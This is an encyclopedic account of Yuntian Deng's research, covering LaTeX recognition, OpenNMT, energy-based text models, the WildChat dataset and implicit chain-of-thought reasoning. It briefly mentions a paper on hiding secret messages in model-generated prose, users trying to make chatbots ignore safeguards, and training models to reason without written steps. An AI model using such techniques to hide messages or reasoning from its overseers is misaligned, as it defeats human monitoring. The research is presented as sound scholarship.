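# Yuntian Deng: career and research from Harvard to the University of Waterloo

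## Education, the Harvard doctorate and Facebook AI Research, to 2023

Yuntian Deng is a computer scientist who studies language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He has been an assistant professor at the University of Waterloo in Canada since August 2024. He is probably best known for WildChat, a public dataset of real conversations between users and ChatGPT, and for his research on implicit chain of thought, in which a model reasons without writing out its steps. He began work on both in 2023. Before that, mostly at Harvard, he worked on generating text, at first from images and sentences in other languages, and later in longer passages that must stay coherent.

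Deng has a bachelor's degree in automation from Tsinghua University and a master's in language technologies from Carnegie Mellon University, according to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) profile *Yuntian Deng*. By September 2016 he was publishing from Harvard, where he completed a PhD in computer science in 2023 under Alexander Rush and Stuart Shieber. He then spent a year as a Young Investigator at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit research institute, advised by Yejin Choi, according to the University of Waterloo's *Yuntian Deng*. During the doctorate he won fellowships from Baidu (2019) and NVIDIA (2021). He also shared the 2022 ACM Gordon Bell Special Prize for COVID-19 research and a best paper award at DAC 2020, a conference on electronic design.

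### Some terms

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text and can write by choosing one piece after another. The pieces are tokens: a token may be a word, part of a word or a digit. To get the probability of a whole passage $x$ of $T$ tokens, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

$$P_{LM}(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

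Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside its network, until the model gives real text a high probability. Fine-tuning continues that training on data for a particular task.

The usual measure of fit is perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as it would be with ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Much of Deng's doctoral work concerns what perplexity does not measure.

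### Formulas from pictures, and a translation toolkit

In 2016 OpenAI had a list of "requests for research", problems it invited outsiders to try. One of them, Im2Latex, was to build a system that takes a picture of a mathematical formula and recovers its code in LaTeX, the markup language in which most mathematicians and physicists type. Existing software combined a recogniser for single symbols with hand-built rules about how formulas are laid out. Deng, Kanervisto and Rush dropped the rules and trained one network on pairs of images and code in *What You Get Is What You See* (2016).

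The model first uses a convolutional network, which picks out local visual patterns, to turn the image into a grid of features. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence item by item, then runs along each row of the grid so that every cell carries some information about its neighbours. Finally, a decoder, in effect a language model with the image as its context, writes the LaTeX one token at a time. At each step, an attention mechanism weights the cells so that the decoder draws mainly on the part of the image it has reached.

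Deng and colleagues extracted 103,556 formulas from the source files of more than 60,000 scientific papers and released them as a dataset, IM2LATEX-100K. Because many different strings of LaTeX produce the same formula, they scored the network by compiling its output and comparing the resulting image with the original. The images matched exactly for 77% of test formulas, compared with 54% for a version without the row-by-row network and 16% for INFTY, the leading commercial system (27% ignoring white space). The remaining errors were often small, such as a parenthesis of the wrong size. The method needed a lot of training data, with about 16,000 examples required to get half the formulas right. On handwritten formulas from a 2014 competition, it scored 39%, against 63% for a commercial product with a large private training set.

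A 2017 version, which added Jeffrey Ling as an author, reduced the computation needed for attention. The network first selected a region from a coarse view of the image, then applied fine attention only within that region. On average, it attended to 16 fine cells and 22 coarse cells per step instead of 355 fine cells, and accuracy fell from 77% to 75%.

In *Teaching Machines to Code*, Singh (2018) worked on the same Im2Latex problem and reported a new best score. OpenNMT's documentation page *Image to Text* offers the Harvard model as a tool users can train on their own images.

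OpenNMT was the larger project. It is an open-source toolkit for neural machine translation, in which one network encodes a source sentence and another writes the translation token by token. The Harvard group and the translation company SYSTRAN launched it in December 2016. In *OpenNMT*, Klein, Kim and colleagues (2017), with Deng as third of five authors, explained that they built it because the big companies kept their systems closed and most academic code gave little support for production use. OpenNMT was a complete rewrite of an earlier Harvard program and had about 4,000 lines of code, compared with over 100,000 for Moses, the standard toolkit of the previous generation. Sharing memory between parts of the computation saved 70% of the graphics card's memory on the default model. In the developers' own English-to-German tests, it trained about 60% faster than Nematus, the University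 of Edinburgh's toolkit, and translated slightly better. The paper was runner-up for best demonstration at the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

By 2018 the project had three versions for different programming frameworks, one of which began as an example by Adam Lerer and Facebook's AI researchers. Klein, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *OpenNMT*, counted more than 100 outside contributors. SYSTRAN had used the toolkit to take third place in English–German translation at WMT 2017, the field's annual competition, and a paper from the travel company Booking.com described its use in a production system. Researchers had also adapted it for parsing, summarization and transliteration. Two outside groups had reported poor results, which Klein and colleagues attributed partly to a default setting that discarded training sentences longer than 50 tokens. Deng worked on the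 project in its early years. Klein, Hernandez and colleagues (2020), who described the toolkit again in *The OpenNMT Neural Machine Translation Toolkit*, were all from SYSTRAN and the company Ubiqus.

Deng's doctoral research moved from translating single sentences towards generating longer text. NVIDIA's fellowship page, *Yuntian Deng*, lists two aims for this research, which were to make generation more efficient and to keep long texts consistent and organised throughout. Some of the Harvard papers had other aims. In 2019, Zachary Ziegler, Deng and Rush showed how to hide a secret message in ordinary-looking prose by using the message to guide a language model's choice of words. In 2021, Keyon Vafa, Deng, David Blei and Rush worked on explaining a model's predictions by searching for the smallest set of earlier words that would lead to the same next word. Abstracts of both papers are on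 the author page *Yuntian Deng* in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research.

### Residual energy-based models

The most mathematical of these projects, *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020), came out of Facebook AI Research. Deng was an intern there, according to his online profile, *Yuntian Deng*. His two papers with Facebook staff date from 2019 and 2020, which suggests that he was there around 2019. The 2020 paper lists Deng under Harvard and his co-authors Anton Bakhtin, Myle Ott, Arthur Szlam and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato under Facebook.

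They started from two weaknesses of generating text one token at a time. The model chooses each token without looking ahead. In training it also predicts each token from real text, but in use it predicts from its own output, so mistakes can build on each other (a problem called exposure bias). An energy-based model avoids both weaknesses because it assigns a whole passage a single number, the energy, which should be low for plausible text and high for implausible text. But turning energies into probabilities requires adding up a term for every possible passage, and with the paper's vocabulary of 50,096 tokens and continuations of 40 tokens, there are about $10^{188}$.

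Deng and colleagues got round this by keeping an ordinary language model, leaving it fixed, and training the energy only to correct it:

$$P(x) \propto P_{LM}(x)\,\exp(-E(x))$$

Here $E(x)$ is the energy of passage $x$. It is called "residual" because it accounts only for what the language model got wrong. If the energy is zero everywhere, the language model is unchanged.

Training turns out to be a matter of telling real text from fake. The researchers gave the language model the first 120 tokens of a real passage and let it write the next 40. They then trained a second network to distinguish the real continuation from the machine's, with

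$$P(\text{real} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(E(x))}$$

An energy of 0 means the network cannot tell. At −2 it gives an 88% chance that the text is real, and at 2 a 12% chance. The reason this simple exercise yields the right correction is a result from statistics called noise contrastive estimation. The ideal classifier's score depends only on how much likelier a passage is under one source than under the other, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough network the energy settles at

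$$E(x) = \log P_{LM}(x) - \log P_{data}(x)$$

where $P_{data}$ is the distribution of real text. Suppose the language model produces some sentence twice as often as people do. The ideal energy is then $\log 2$, about 0.69, and $\exp(-0.69)$ is one half, which cancels the excess exactly.

To generate text, the language model first writes a large batch of candidate continuations. The energy network scores each one, and the program then picks a single candidate, number $i$, with probability

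$$\frac{\exp(-E(x_i))}{\sum_j \exp(-E(x_j))}$$

$P_{LM}$ does not appear in the weights because the candidates are already sampled in proportion to it. If three candidates have energies 0, 1 and 2, their weights are 1, 0.368 and 0.135, which sum to 1.503, so the program keeps them with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same amount to all three energies would not change these probabilities. With infinitely many candidates, this procedure samples exactly from the corrected model. In the tests with human judges, the researchers used 10,000 candidates and restricted the language model to its ten most likely tokens at each step, which improves the candidates but gives up exactness.

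Deng and colleagues acknowledged that Bin Wang and Zhijian Ou had used both the formula and the training method for speech recognition in 2018. The Facebook paper added a way to estimate the corrected model's perplexity, which allowed comparison with ordinary language models, and evidence that the corrected model wrote better text. Each estimate is a range between a lower and an upper bound. At the final token of a passage, where the exact value can be computed, the estimates were close to it.

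Test perplexities on a large collection of news articles and a smaller one of fiction were as follows (lower is better).

| Model | Parameters (millions) | News | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base language model | 203 | 17.57 | 18.29 |
| Larger language model | 408 | 15.74 | 16.99 |
| Base model + energy network reading left to right | 203 + 203 | 15.57–15.58 | 16.98–17.00 |
| Base model + energy network reading in both directions (RoBERTa-Large) | 203 + 355 | 13.97–14.00 | 15.33–15.36 |

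In the third row, where the energy network reads only left to right, the method did no better than building a bigger language model. The gain came from networks that read the text on both sides of each word, which an ordinary language model cannot do because it has not yet written what comes next. RoBERTa-Large also had the advantage of outside training data, so the last row is not a fair comparison. A cleaner test used deeper base models, no outside data and about the same total number of parameters on each side. The corrected model still did better on news, with about 12.4 against 13.92.

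Human judges agreed by a modest margin. On 333 news passages, three crowd workers each chose between two continuations. They preferred the corrected model with a two-directional energy network to the base model on 56% to 59% of passages, and to the larger language model on 58% to 60%. The version with a left-to-right energy network had no significant advantage. The judges also did not clearly favour the larger language model over the base model, although the larger model's perplexity was almost two points lower. They preferred real text to the best corrected model's output on 55% of passages.

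Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the method can only choose among passages that the language model already writes. If the base model is poor, there may be nothing good to choose, and the energy network will learn little beyond spotting crude machine errors. Using ten thousand candidates for 40 tokens also takes a lot of computing, though little compared with the alternatives for energy-based models. Picking among many samples with a separately trained scorer has since become common with far stronger models, though the scorers now mostly learn from human preferences or from checks on whether an answer is correct.

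### Testing whether long text holds together

The judges' indifference to a two-point difference in perplexity suggested that the measure leaves something out. Deng, Kuleshov and Rush (2022) studied this gap in *Model Criticism for Long-Form Text Generation*, asking whether a model that writes fluent sentences also gets the larger structure of a document right. Rush had by then moved to Cornell, where Volodymyr Kuleshov also worked.

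Model criticism is an older idea from statistics: compare a summary of real data with the same summary of a model's output. Deng and colleagues applied it to hidden structure. They chose a simple statistical model, the critic, that describes one aspect of a text, for instance the order of its sections. They reduced each document to that aspect, written $z$, and asked how probable $z$ is according to the critic:

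$$T_c(x) = -\mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_c(z \mid x)} \log P_c(z)$$

When $z$ is a sequence of $M$ items, $\exp(T_c/M)$ is a perplexity over structure instead of words, which they called latent perplexity. If the generated documents score very differently from real ones, the language model is not reproducing the structure of real documents.

They first tried this on an artificial language whose structure they knew. Each text followed a hidden sequence of 50 states, and each state produced a short run of symbols. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, reached a perplexity of 2.28 on the symbols, close to the best possible 1.99. But its latent perplexity was about 65, against 44 for the real data, which showed that it had learned the short runs of symbols much better than the sequence of states behind them.

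For real text, they fine-tuned the language models GPT-2 small and GPT-Neo small on Wikipedia articles and two sets of scientific papers, then used them to generate whole documents. A separate classifier labelled each section by type. One generated article had two "background" sections in a row and then one on "personal life", an order that real articles rarely follow. On Wikipedia, latent perplexity was 4.80 for real articles, 5.47 for GPT-2's and 10.22 for GPT-Neo's.

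The gap narrowed when the training text kept its section titles. On one set of scientific papers, titles lowered GPT-2's latent perplexity from 9.52 to 6.72 (real papers scored 3.87), while word-level perplexity barely changed, from 14.13 to 13.94. Deng and colleagues compared the titles to chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. Putting the plan into words seemed to help the model follow it. For medical papers, human annotators judged the organisation sensible in 88% of documents from the model trained with titles, 71% from the model trained without them, and 87% of real papers.

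The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a lower word perplexity on Wikipedia without titles than the smallest, with 117 million (11.99 versus 15.84), but its latent perplexity was no better (5.56 versus 5.47).

A second critic looked at coreference, meaning who words like "she" or "his" refer to. In articles about films, both models' coreference patterns differed from those in real articles (7.22 for GPT-2 and 6.93 for GPT-Neo, against 6.26 for real articles), and larger versions of GPT-2 were again no better. The researchers also compared topics, using a statistical model of which ones tend to occur together, such as poets and publishers, and found generated and real documents nearly indistinguishable. They thought this was probably an easier task, since topics only have to appear in the same document, in any order.

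A lower latent perplexity is not always better, because a model that sticks to the most common patterns can score below real text, as GPT-2 trained with titles did on Wikipedia (4.67). Matching real text on one aspect also doesn't show that a model matches it on others. The models tested were small and released between 2019 and 2021. Deng and colleagues noted that some abilities appear only in models with tens of billions of parameters, and left open whether scale would fix the faults they had found. Those faults have largely disappeared in documents of this length. Today's leading models are far larger, have further training on instructions and human feedback, and routinely write long documents in a sensible order.

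### The dissertation and its advisers

Deng's dissertation, *Structure Modeling for Language Models* (Deng, 2023), dated 12 May 2023, brings this work together. He observes that a book loses its coherence without a logical flow between its chapters, and argues that a model of text therefore has to represent such structure. One half is about measurement and contains the results on section order, coreference and topics. Its main lesson is that better modelling of the surface does not guarantee better modelling of the structure. The other half presents techniques for building structure into models, which Deng groups as factorized, hierarchical and global. The residual model fits the global group because it scores a passage as a whole. Deng claims that the techniques improve coherence and transparency and save computation and data.

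Deng credits one of his two advisers, Rush, with his decision to stay in academia. "I hope to become an advisor like him," he said in the University of Waterloo interview *Meet Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist who studies natural language processing* (2024). He said his other adviser, Shieber, taught him to ask what will still matter years later.

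## WildChat: collecting real conversations with ChatGPT, from 2023

Yejin Choi became Deng's third adviser during his postdoc at AI2. In the University of Waterloo interview, he said Choi's career had shown him that "an initially underappreciated line of work" can eventually become widely accepted. His year at AI2 probably began in mid-2023, soon after he finished his dissertation.

WildChat, Deng's best-known project of 2023, began shortly before his postdoc. His homepage says he launched a free GPT chatbot on 29 March 2023, while he was still at Harvard. He had adapted it from code by Yuvraj Sharma to collect dialogue for research from the start. On the same day he launched OpenAIWatch, a site that tracks how GPT-4's drawings of a unicorn vary even on a setting that should always pick the most likely token.

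ChatGPT had then been public for four months, but researchers outside OpenAI mostly could not see what people typed into it. Deng told the University of Waterloo that WildChat was meant to let researchers study real interactions and "identify mistakes and model limitations".

Wenting Zhao, a doctoral student at Cornell and an intern at AI2, contributed equally with Deng to WildChat. The other members of the team were Xiang Ren, Jack Hessel, Claire Cardie and Choi. They released the first version, with 650,000 conversations, in November 2023, a week after Deng's first paper on implicit chain of thought. AI2 gave Zhao its Outstanding Intern Award two months later, according to Zhao's homepage. WildChat had grown to a million conversations by the time the team presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in May 2024.

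### From a chat window to a dataset

The team offered free use of the models in exchange for the right to publish the conversations. They put two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where anyone can host a small AI program for the public. One ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4, which OpenAI otherwise offered mainly to paying customers. Visitors did not need an account or have to give a name. Before typing anything, they had to accept an agreement on how their data would be collected, used and shared, and then confirm a second time.

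The model keeps no memory between requests, so the chatbot resends the whole exchange each time the user adds a message. The server therefore recorded separate turns, each containing the user's message, everything before it, and the reply. To rebuild the conversations, the team matched the history in each turn with earlier turns, and checked the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and the technical information that browsers send with a request.

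They then used software to find and remove personal details such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. They looked up the country and state for each IP address, then replaced the address with a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same address. Researchers can therefore tell that two conversations came from the same IP address without seeing the address.

The dataset contains 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, with about two and a half turns per conversation. They cover 68 languages, though English accounts for 53% of the turns. About 24% of the conversations are with GPT-4. The Allen Institute for AI says they took place between 9 April 2023 and 30 April 2024.

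WildChat's conversations are with the models behind ChatGPT, not with OpenAI's own website. As a result, the Allen Institute for AI notes, GPT-4 in WildChat might answer GPT-3 when asked which version it was. It answered correctly on OpenAI's site, perhaps because OpenAI had put hidden instructions before the conversation there.

The team also used two automatic classifiers to measure how many of the users' messages were toxic, a label that covers hateful, sexual, violent and harassing text. At least one classifier flagged 10.46% of user turns, but both flagged only 3.73%, so they disagreed on nearly two thirds of the flagged messages. In a dataset of 2.5 million turns, those rates correspond to roughly 265,000 and 95,000 toxic messages. Any single toxicity rate for WildChat therefore depends heavily on the choice of classifier. The true rate could also fall outside this range, since both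 classifiers can miss the same insult or flag the same harmless medical question. Some users also tried to get the models to ignore their safeguards, which made the data useful for safety research.

As a demonstration, the team fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on the conversations. The resulting model, WildLlama, which is now outdated, could predict the user's messages as well as the assistant's replies.

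Collection continued after Deng moved to Waterloo. In August 2025 he announced WildChat-4.8M, a dataset of 4.8 million conversations. By then the public chatbots had also offered o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length before answering.

### Who was typing

The Allen Institute for AI acknowledged that the chatbot, hosted on Hugging Face, mainly attracted developers and others connected to the IT sector, so its users did not represent the general public. The institute added that anonymity might encourage conversations people would avoid on a site that required registration. The toxicity figures may therefore be higher than they would be on an ordinary service.

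In August 2024 Jeremy B. Merrill and Rachel Lerman of the Washington Post published an analysis of WildChat's English-language conversations. Simon Willison, a programmer they interviewed, gave the breakdown in *What do people really ask chatbots?*. In a random sample of 458 queries, 21% were creative writing and role-play, 18% homework help, 17% search and other inquiries, 15% work or business, and 7% coding. With a sample of that size, the 21% could easily be off by four percentage points. Merrill and Lerman wrote that researchers considered the conversations "largely representative" of how people use chatbots, according to beSpacific's extract from the article.

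The best evidence against that view comes from Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) at Microsoft Research, who compared WildChat-4.8M with 2024 conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They used a language model to sort each conversation by subject and by what the user wanted. The shares for some subjects, among people who used each service on ten days or fewer, were as follows.

| Subject | Bing Copilot | WildChat-4.8M |
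|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |

Hicke and Tomlinson found that even WildChat's occasional users resembled Copilot's high-activity users more than its low-activity ones. They compared the groups using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For conversation subjects, the divergence between WildChat users and Copilot users was 0.28 for the low-activity group and 0.19 for the high-activity group. For users' aims, the figures were 0.34 and 0.26. They concluded that WildChat over-represents practised "power" users and does not reflect typical use.

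Copilot is an unusual basis for comparison because Microsoft attached it to a search engine, and at the start of the study period 62% of its conversations were simple factual look-ups. That must explain some of the gap. But WildChat's skew towards programming is also what one would expect given where Deng and colleagues hosted their chatbots, and AI2 had warned of it. WildChat is good evidence that people use chatbots in certain ways, but much weaker evidence of how common those uses are.

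The larger release also contains a lot of automated traffic. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes in the number of daily conversations and IP addresses in its later part, caused by large numbers of messages built on identical templates, for jobs such as translating text or picking out names. Somebody was apparently using the chatbot as a free connection for their own software. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore analysed only conversations from before September 2024. Some templated messages remained, but removing them made no significant difference to the trends.

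The 4.8 million figure overstates how much real conversation the release contains. A uniform random sample of the whole release will include a lot of text that no person typed as part of a conversation.

Following individuals through the data is harder still. One person with a phone and a laptop may appear as two IP addresses, and a whole office may appear as one. Hicke and Tomlinson dropped addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, and those with more than 161 conversations. That left 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 addresses, or about 1.4 each, so most addresses offer no history to follow. (The earliest conversation dates from 9 March 2023, which suggests that a version of the chatbot was running before Deng announced it.)

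### What the users agreed to

Everyone whose conversations are in WildChat had agreed to their publication, unlike people whose data researchers scrape without asking. Objections to the dataset concern what users typed after agreeing and how well the software cleaned that text.

In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues looked for personal disclosures in the million-conversation release and described what they found as "alarmingly sensitive". Personal identifiers appeared in unexpected places, including 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code, presumably because people paste in whole letters and files. Detecting identifiers was not enough, because a message can describe someone's sexual preferences or drug use in detail without containing a name or number for the software to remove. The criticism came partly from within the WildChat team, since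 Choi was an author of both papers.

A reporter who read the data for The Atlantic had a similar impression. *Shh, ChatGPT. That's a Secret*, published in October 2024, described a man trying to save his marriage, a minor worried about possible legal charges, and a school case manager who detailed particular students' learning disabilities. The reporter acknowledged that the researchers had gathered the conversations with consent, and mostly criticized AI companies, which hold far more of them.

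The case manager example is the hardest of these to defend because the students never agreed to publication. The man could agree to publish his own troubles, even if he later forgot agreeing. A chatbot's consent form covers only the person typing, even if that person confirms twice.

Survey evidence suggests that the team chose the right safeguards in principle. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports an experiment in which 300 American ChatGPT users each judged 30 short scenarios about sharing chatbot data. Informed consent, anonymisation and the removal of personal details significantly affected what they found acceptable. Whether the data went to a hospital or a technology company, and whether it was used for research or advertising, made no significant difference. By that standard, WildChat's weak point is that personal details were not completely removed.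 The participants were also judging scenarios in which the safeguards worked as stated.

### Tools and tests built on the data

A million conversations are too many to read, so in June 2024 Deng built a website for searching them, which became WildVis. Visitors can filter by keyword, language, country, toxicity or hashed IP address. They can also view the conversations on a map that places messages with similar meanings close together. The program computes the positions in advance and stores them in compressed form, so it can respond within seconds. The ACL Anthology lists the paper under the same six authors as WildChat, with Deng first. One of the paper's examples traces a single user's habits. This is useful for research, but it also lets a reader collect everything sent from one IP address, and details that are harmless alone may together identify a person.

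WildBench used the conversations to test language models. Bill Yuchen Lin led the project, with Deng, Choi and five others. They chose 1,024 difficult requests from real users and had a strong language model grade other models' answers, using a checklist written for each request. For the top models, one of WildBench's two scores had a correlation of 0.98 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard (later audited by Deng) that ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. That was a good result for a test that needs no human voters, but the method depends on the grader being at least as good as the models it grades.

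In 2025 Wentao Zhang, Woojeong Kim and Deng used the data to build WildChat-AQA, a benchmark of 6,027 questions about patterns across 182,330 conversations. An example is which concerns are growing among users in a particular place. Most tests give a model one conversation at a time, but here a system has to find the relevant conversations and combine information from them. Existing methods either reasoned poorly over so much text or cost too much to run.

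According to Deng's homepage, Anthropic also used WildChat to evaluate refusals in Claude 3, and OpenAI used it in safety evaluation of o1. A model can fail a test of refusals by helping with something harmful or by turning down a harmless request that sounds bad. Real messages suit such a test because people who write test questions professionally tend to make the difference between harmful and harmless requests too clear.

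NYU DICE Lab's *WildChat 50M* keeps the users' messages from WildChat and replaces the answers with responses from many open models. Each model responded to the same conversations, nearly a million per model, so researchers can compare the models as sources of training data.

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 users through about 140,000 sessions. They separated what people asked for from how they phrased it, such as a habitual "please write me". Users settled into their phrasing within a handful of sessions. Phrases that someone used early on recurred 5 to 50 times more often than expected, and people who varied their wording more at the start kept using the chatbot for longer. Switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 led to some new experimentation. Zhu and colleagues identified users by hashed IP address, which is an imperfect way to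 track individuals, and they did not claim that early variety causes people to stay. But Hicke and Tomlinson also found that habits change little, using Copilot's login and cookie records, which identify users more reliably, so the main result probably does not depend on the use of IP addresses.

### Failures that users do not mention

Deng had hoped that WildChat would expose models' mistakes. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) made the largest attempt to use it that way. They preferred WildChat to data from services such as Chatbot Arena, whose users come to judge the models and behave accordingly.

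They randomly sampled 100,000 English conversations, after leaving out immediate refusals and those marked as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. Several models first tagged each turn using 50 signals for the assistant's behaviour and 13 for the user's, such as an expression of frustration. Claude Opus 4.6, a far stronger model than those in the data, then did the final labelling, deciding from the list of signals alone whether something had gone wrong and whether the user had shown it.

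Opus marked 62,557 conversations, or 63%, as failures. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, so a company that looked only for complaints and corrections would miss most failures. Another 12% were visible failures and 9% were mixed. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the user abruptly stops. Plausible answers that didn't quite address the user's question were also common, as were confident wrong answers that the user accepted.

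The 63% figure should be read with caution. GPT-5.4 labelled a sample of 10,000 conversations by the same method and agreed with Opus on 94% of the failure labels, but both models may apply a standard that people would find too strict. The signals of trouble include giving users more than they asked for. Also, 63% of the conversations consist of a single message and reply, which leaves the user no chance to complain. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the invisible share of failures fell to 50%, which is still high but probably a fairer estimate of how often people let a failure pass.

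To test whether better models still had the problem, they had four newer ones answer the requests from 2,000 single-message conversations: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%. Sonnet was much less likely than the original models to go off topic or to proceed without asking what the user meant, but it more often gave too much.

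Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but the rerun is weak evidence of this because no user was there to react to the new answers. In one of the four cases, Opus was also grading its own answers. Settling the question would require new conversations between people and current models, which Potts and Sudhof expect to be difficult for open research to obtain.

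## Teaching language models to reason without written steps, from 2023

A language model often does better on a question with several steps if it first writes out its working, or chain of thought. To add 30 history books and 25 literature books, for example, it writes "30 + 25" and then "55". Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so it can use intermediate results in later steps. But the extra tokens take time to generate. In Deng's experiments, multiplying two five-digit numbers took about 75 tokens of working for an answer of about 11 tokens.

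Deng wanted to know whether a model could learn from written steps and then answer without writing them. During training, the steps show the model how to get from the question to the answer. When the model is in use, they record its intermediate results, which may not need to be in words. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for the next layer to work on. Deng's idea was to have the model keep its intermediate results in those hidden states. He and his colleagues named this method implicit chain of thought.

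### Copying a teacher's hidden states

Deng and Shieber developed the first method with four researchers at Microsoft. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, which uses three networks. The first, the teacher, had already learned to solve problems with written steps. Its hidden states form a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each token of the written steps. The researchers kept one state from each layer, choosing later tokens for higher layers. They then trained a second network, the student, to produce the answer from the problem and these states.

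The student could not rely on the teacher when solving new problems, because the teacher would have to write out the steps first. So the researchers trained a third network, the emulator, to predict the teacher's states from the problem alone. Finally, they joined the emulator to the student and trained the pair on answers only, so the emulator no longer had to follow the teacher's way of working.

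School maths problems were difficult because the same steps can come in different orders. "30 + 25" and "25 + 30" produce different hidden states, and an emulator that minimises its average squared error will predict their midpoint, which corresponds to neither. Letting the emulator choose among several predictions raised GPT-2 Small's accuracy from 11% to 20% on validation problems from GSM8K, a collection of such problems in words.

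GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, solved 96% of five-digit multiplications this way, compared with 2% after training on answers alone. GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, solved 97% at four digits but only 10% at five. Deng and colleagues suggested that the smaller model might have too few layers for the calculation. Their next method reached 95% at five digits with GPT-2 Small, so the number of layers was not the main obstacle.

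The first method was also cumbersome because it needed a teacher and an emulator, and running the emulator made answers about 30% slower than answering directly. It also packed all the reasoning into the hidden states at one position in the text.

### Removing the steps a token at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber replaced the three networks with one in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (May 2024). Their method, Stepwise Internalization, starts with a model that writes all its steps. They then fine-tune it while gradually deleting the steps from the training examples, until only the problem and the answer remain.

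Let $x$ be the problem, $z_1, \dots, z_m$ the tokens of working and $y$ the answer. At first, training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$-\log P_\theta(y, z_{1:m} \mid x)$$

which makes the correct working and answer as probable as possible. At training step $t$, the first $s(t)$ tokens of working are missing, and the quantity to minimise becomes

$$-\log P_\theta(y, z_{1+\min(s(t),m):m} \mid x), \qquad s(t) = \left\lfloor \Delta \frac{t}{T} \right\rfloor$$

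$T$ is the number of training steps in an epoch, one pass through the data, and $\Delta$ is the number of tokens to remove per epoch. The half-brackets mean rounding down. With $\Delta = 8$, the value in the main experiments, training removes one more token every eighth of an epoch. The written steps for multiplying nine-digit numbers take up 246 tokens, so all of them are removed after about 31 epochs.

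The paper's example is 12 × 34. The researchers wrote every number backwards so that the model produces the units first, as people do when they carry. The working consists of 12 × 4 = 48, written "8 4", and 12 × 30 = 360, written "0 6 3". With the plus sign, that makes six tokens. The answer, 408, becomes "8 0 4".

| Stage | Problem | Working the model must write | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
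| 1 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | 2 1 × 4 3 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | 2 1 × 4 3 | (none) | 8 0 4 |

By stage 3 the model no longer writes 48 but still has to add it to 360. At stage 6 the training example is identical to one for a model never trained on written steps, so the only difference is what this model learned in the earlier stages.

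Each removal changes the task abruptly, and early training runs were unstable. Deng and colleagues made two additions to deal with this. The first was to reset the optimizer's statistics at every removal. The optimizer, which updates the model's parameters, uses statistics from earlier updates to decide how far to move each parameter, and these are out of date once a token disappears.

The second addition, Removal Smoothing, occasionally removes extra tokens ahead of schedule. The number of extra tokens, $o$, is random, with

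$$P(o) \propto \exp(-\lambda o), \qquad o = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

The researchers set $\lambda = 4$, which makes the chance of no extra removal $1 - e^{-4}$, or about 98%. In the other 2% of cases, the extra removal gives the model early practice at the next stage. In a test on seven-digit multiplication without this smoothing, accuracy fell to zero after about 50 removals and never recovered. Without the optimizer reset, accuracy collapsed at around 100 removals.

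Removing the written steps from the end instead of the beginning also worked much worse. Deng and colleagues suspect that late steps are harder for the model to do internally because they depend on earlier ones and leave it only a few positions to compute them in, while it can spread early steps across its hidden states for the whole problem.

### Results on multiplication and school maths

GPT-2 Small has 117 million parameters and was already an old model in 2024. Its accuracy at multiplying two numbers of equal length was as follows.

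| Training | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps, in training and in use | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Copying hidden states (2023) | 97% | 10% | – | – |
| Stepwise Internalization (2024) | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

At nine digits, the model was about 11 times as fast as one that wrote its steps. At 11 digits it could not internalize all the steps, but a version that still wrote some of them got over 70% right at four times the speed. The method later reached 99.5% on 20-digit numbers, according to *Implicit Chain-of-Thought*, the abstract of a talk at Cambridge (Deng, 2025).

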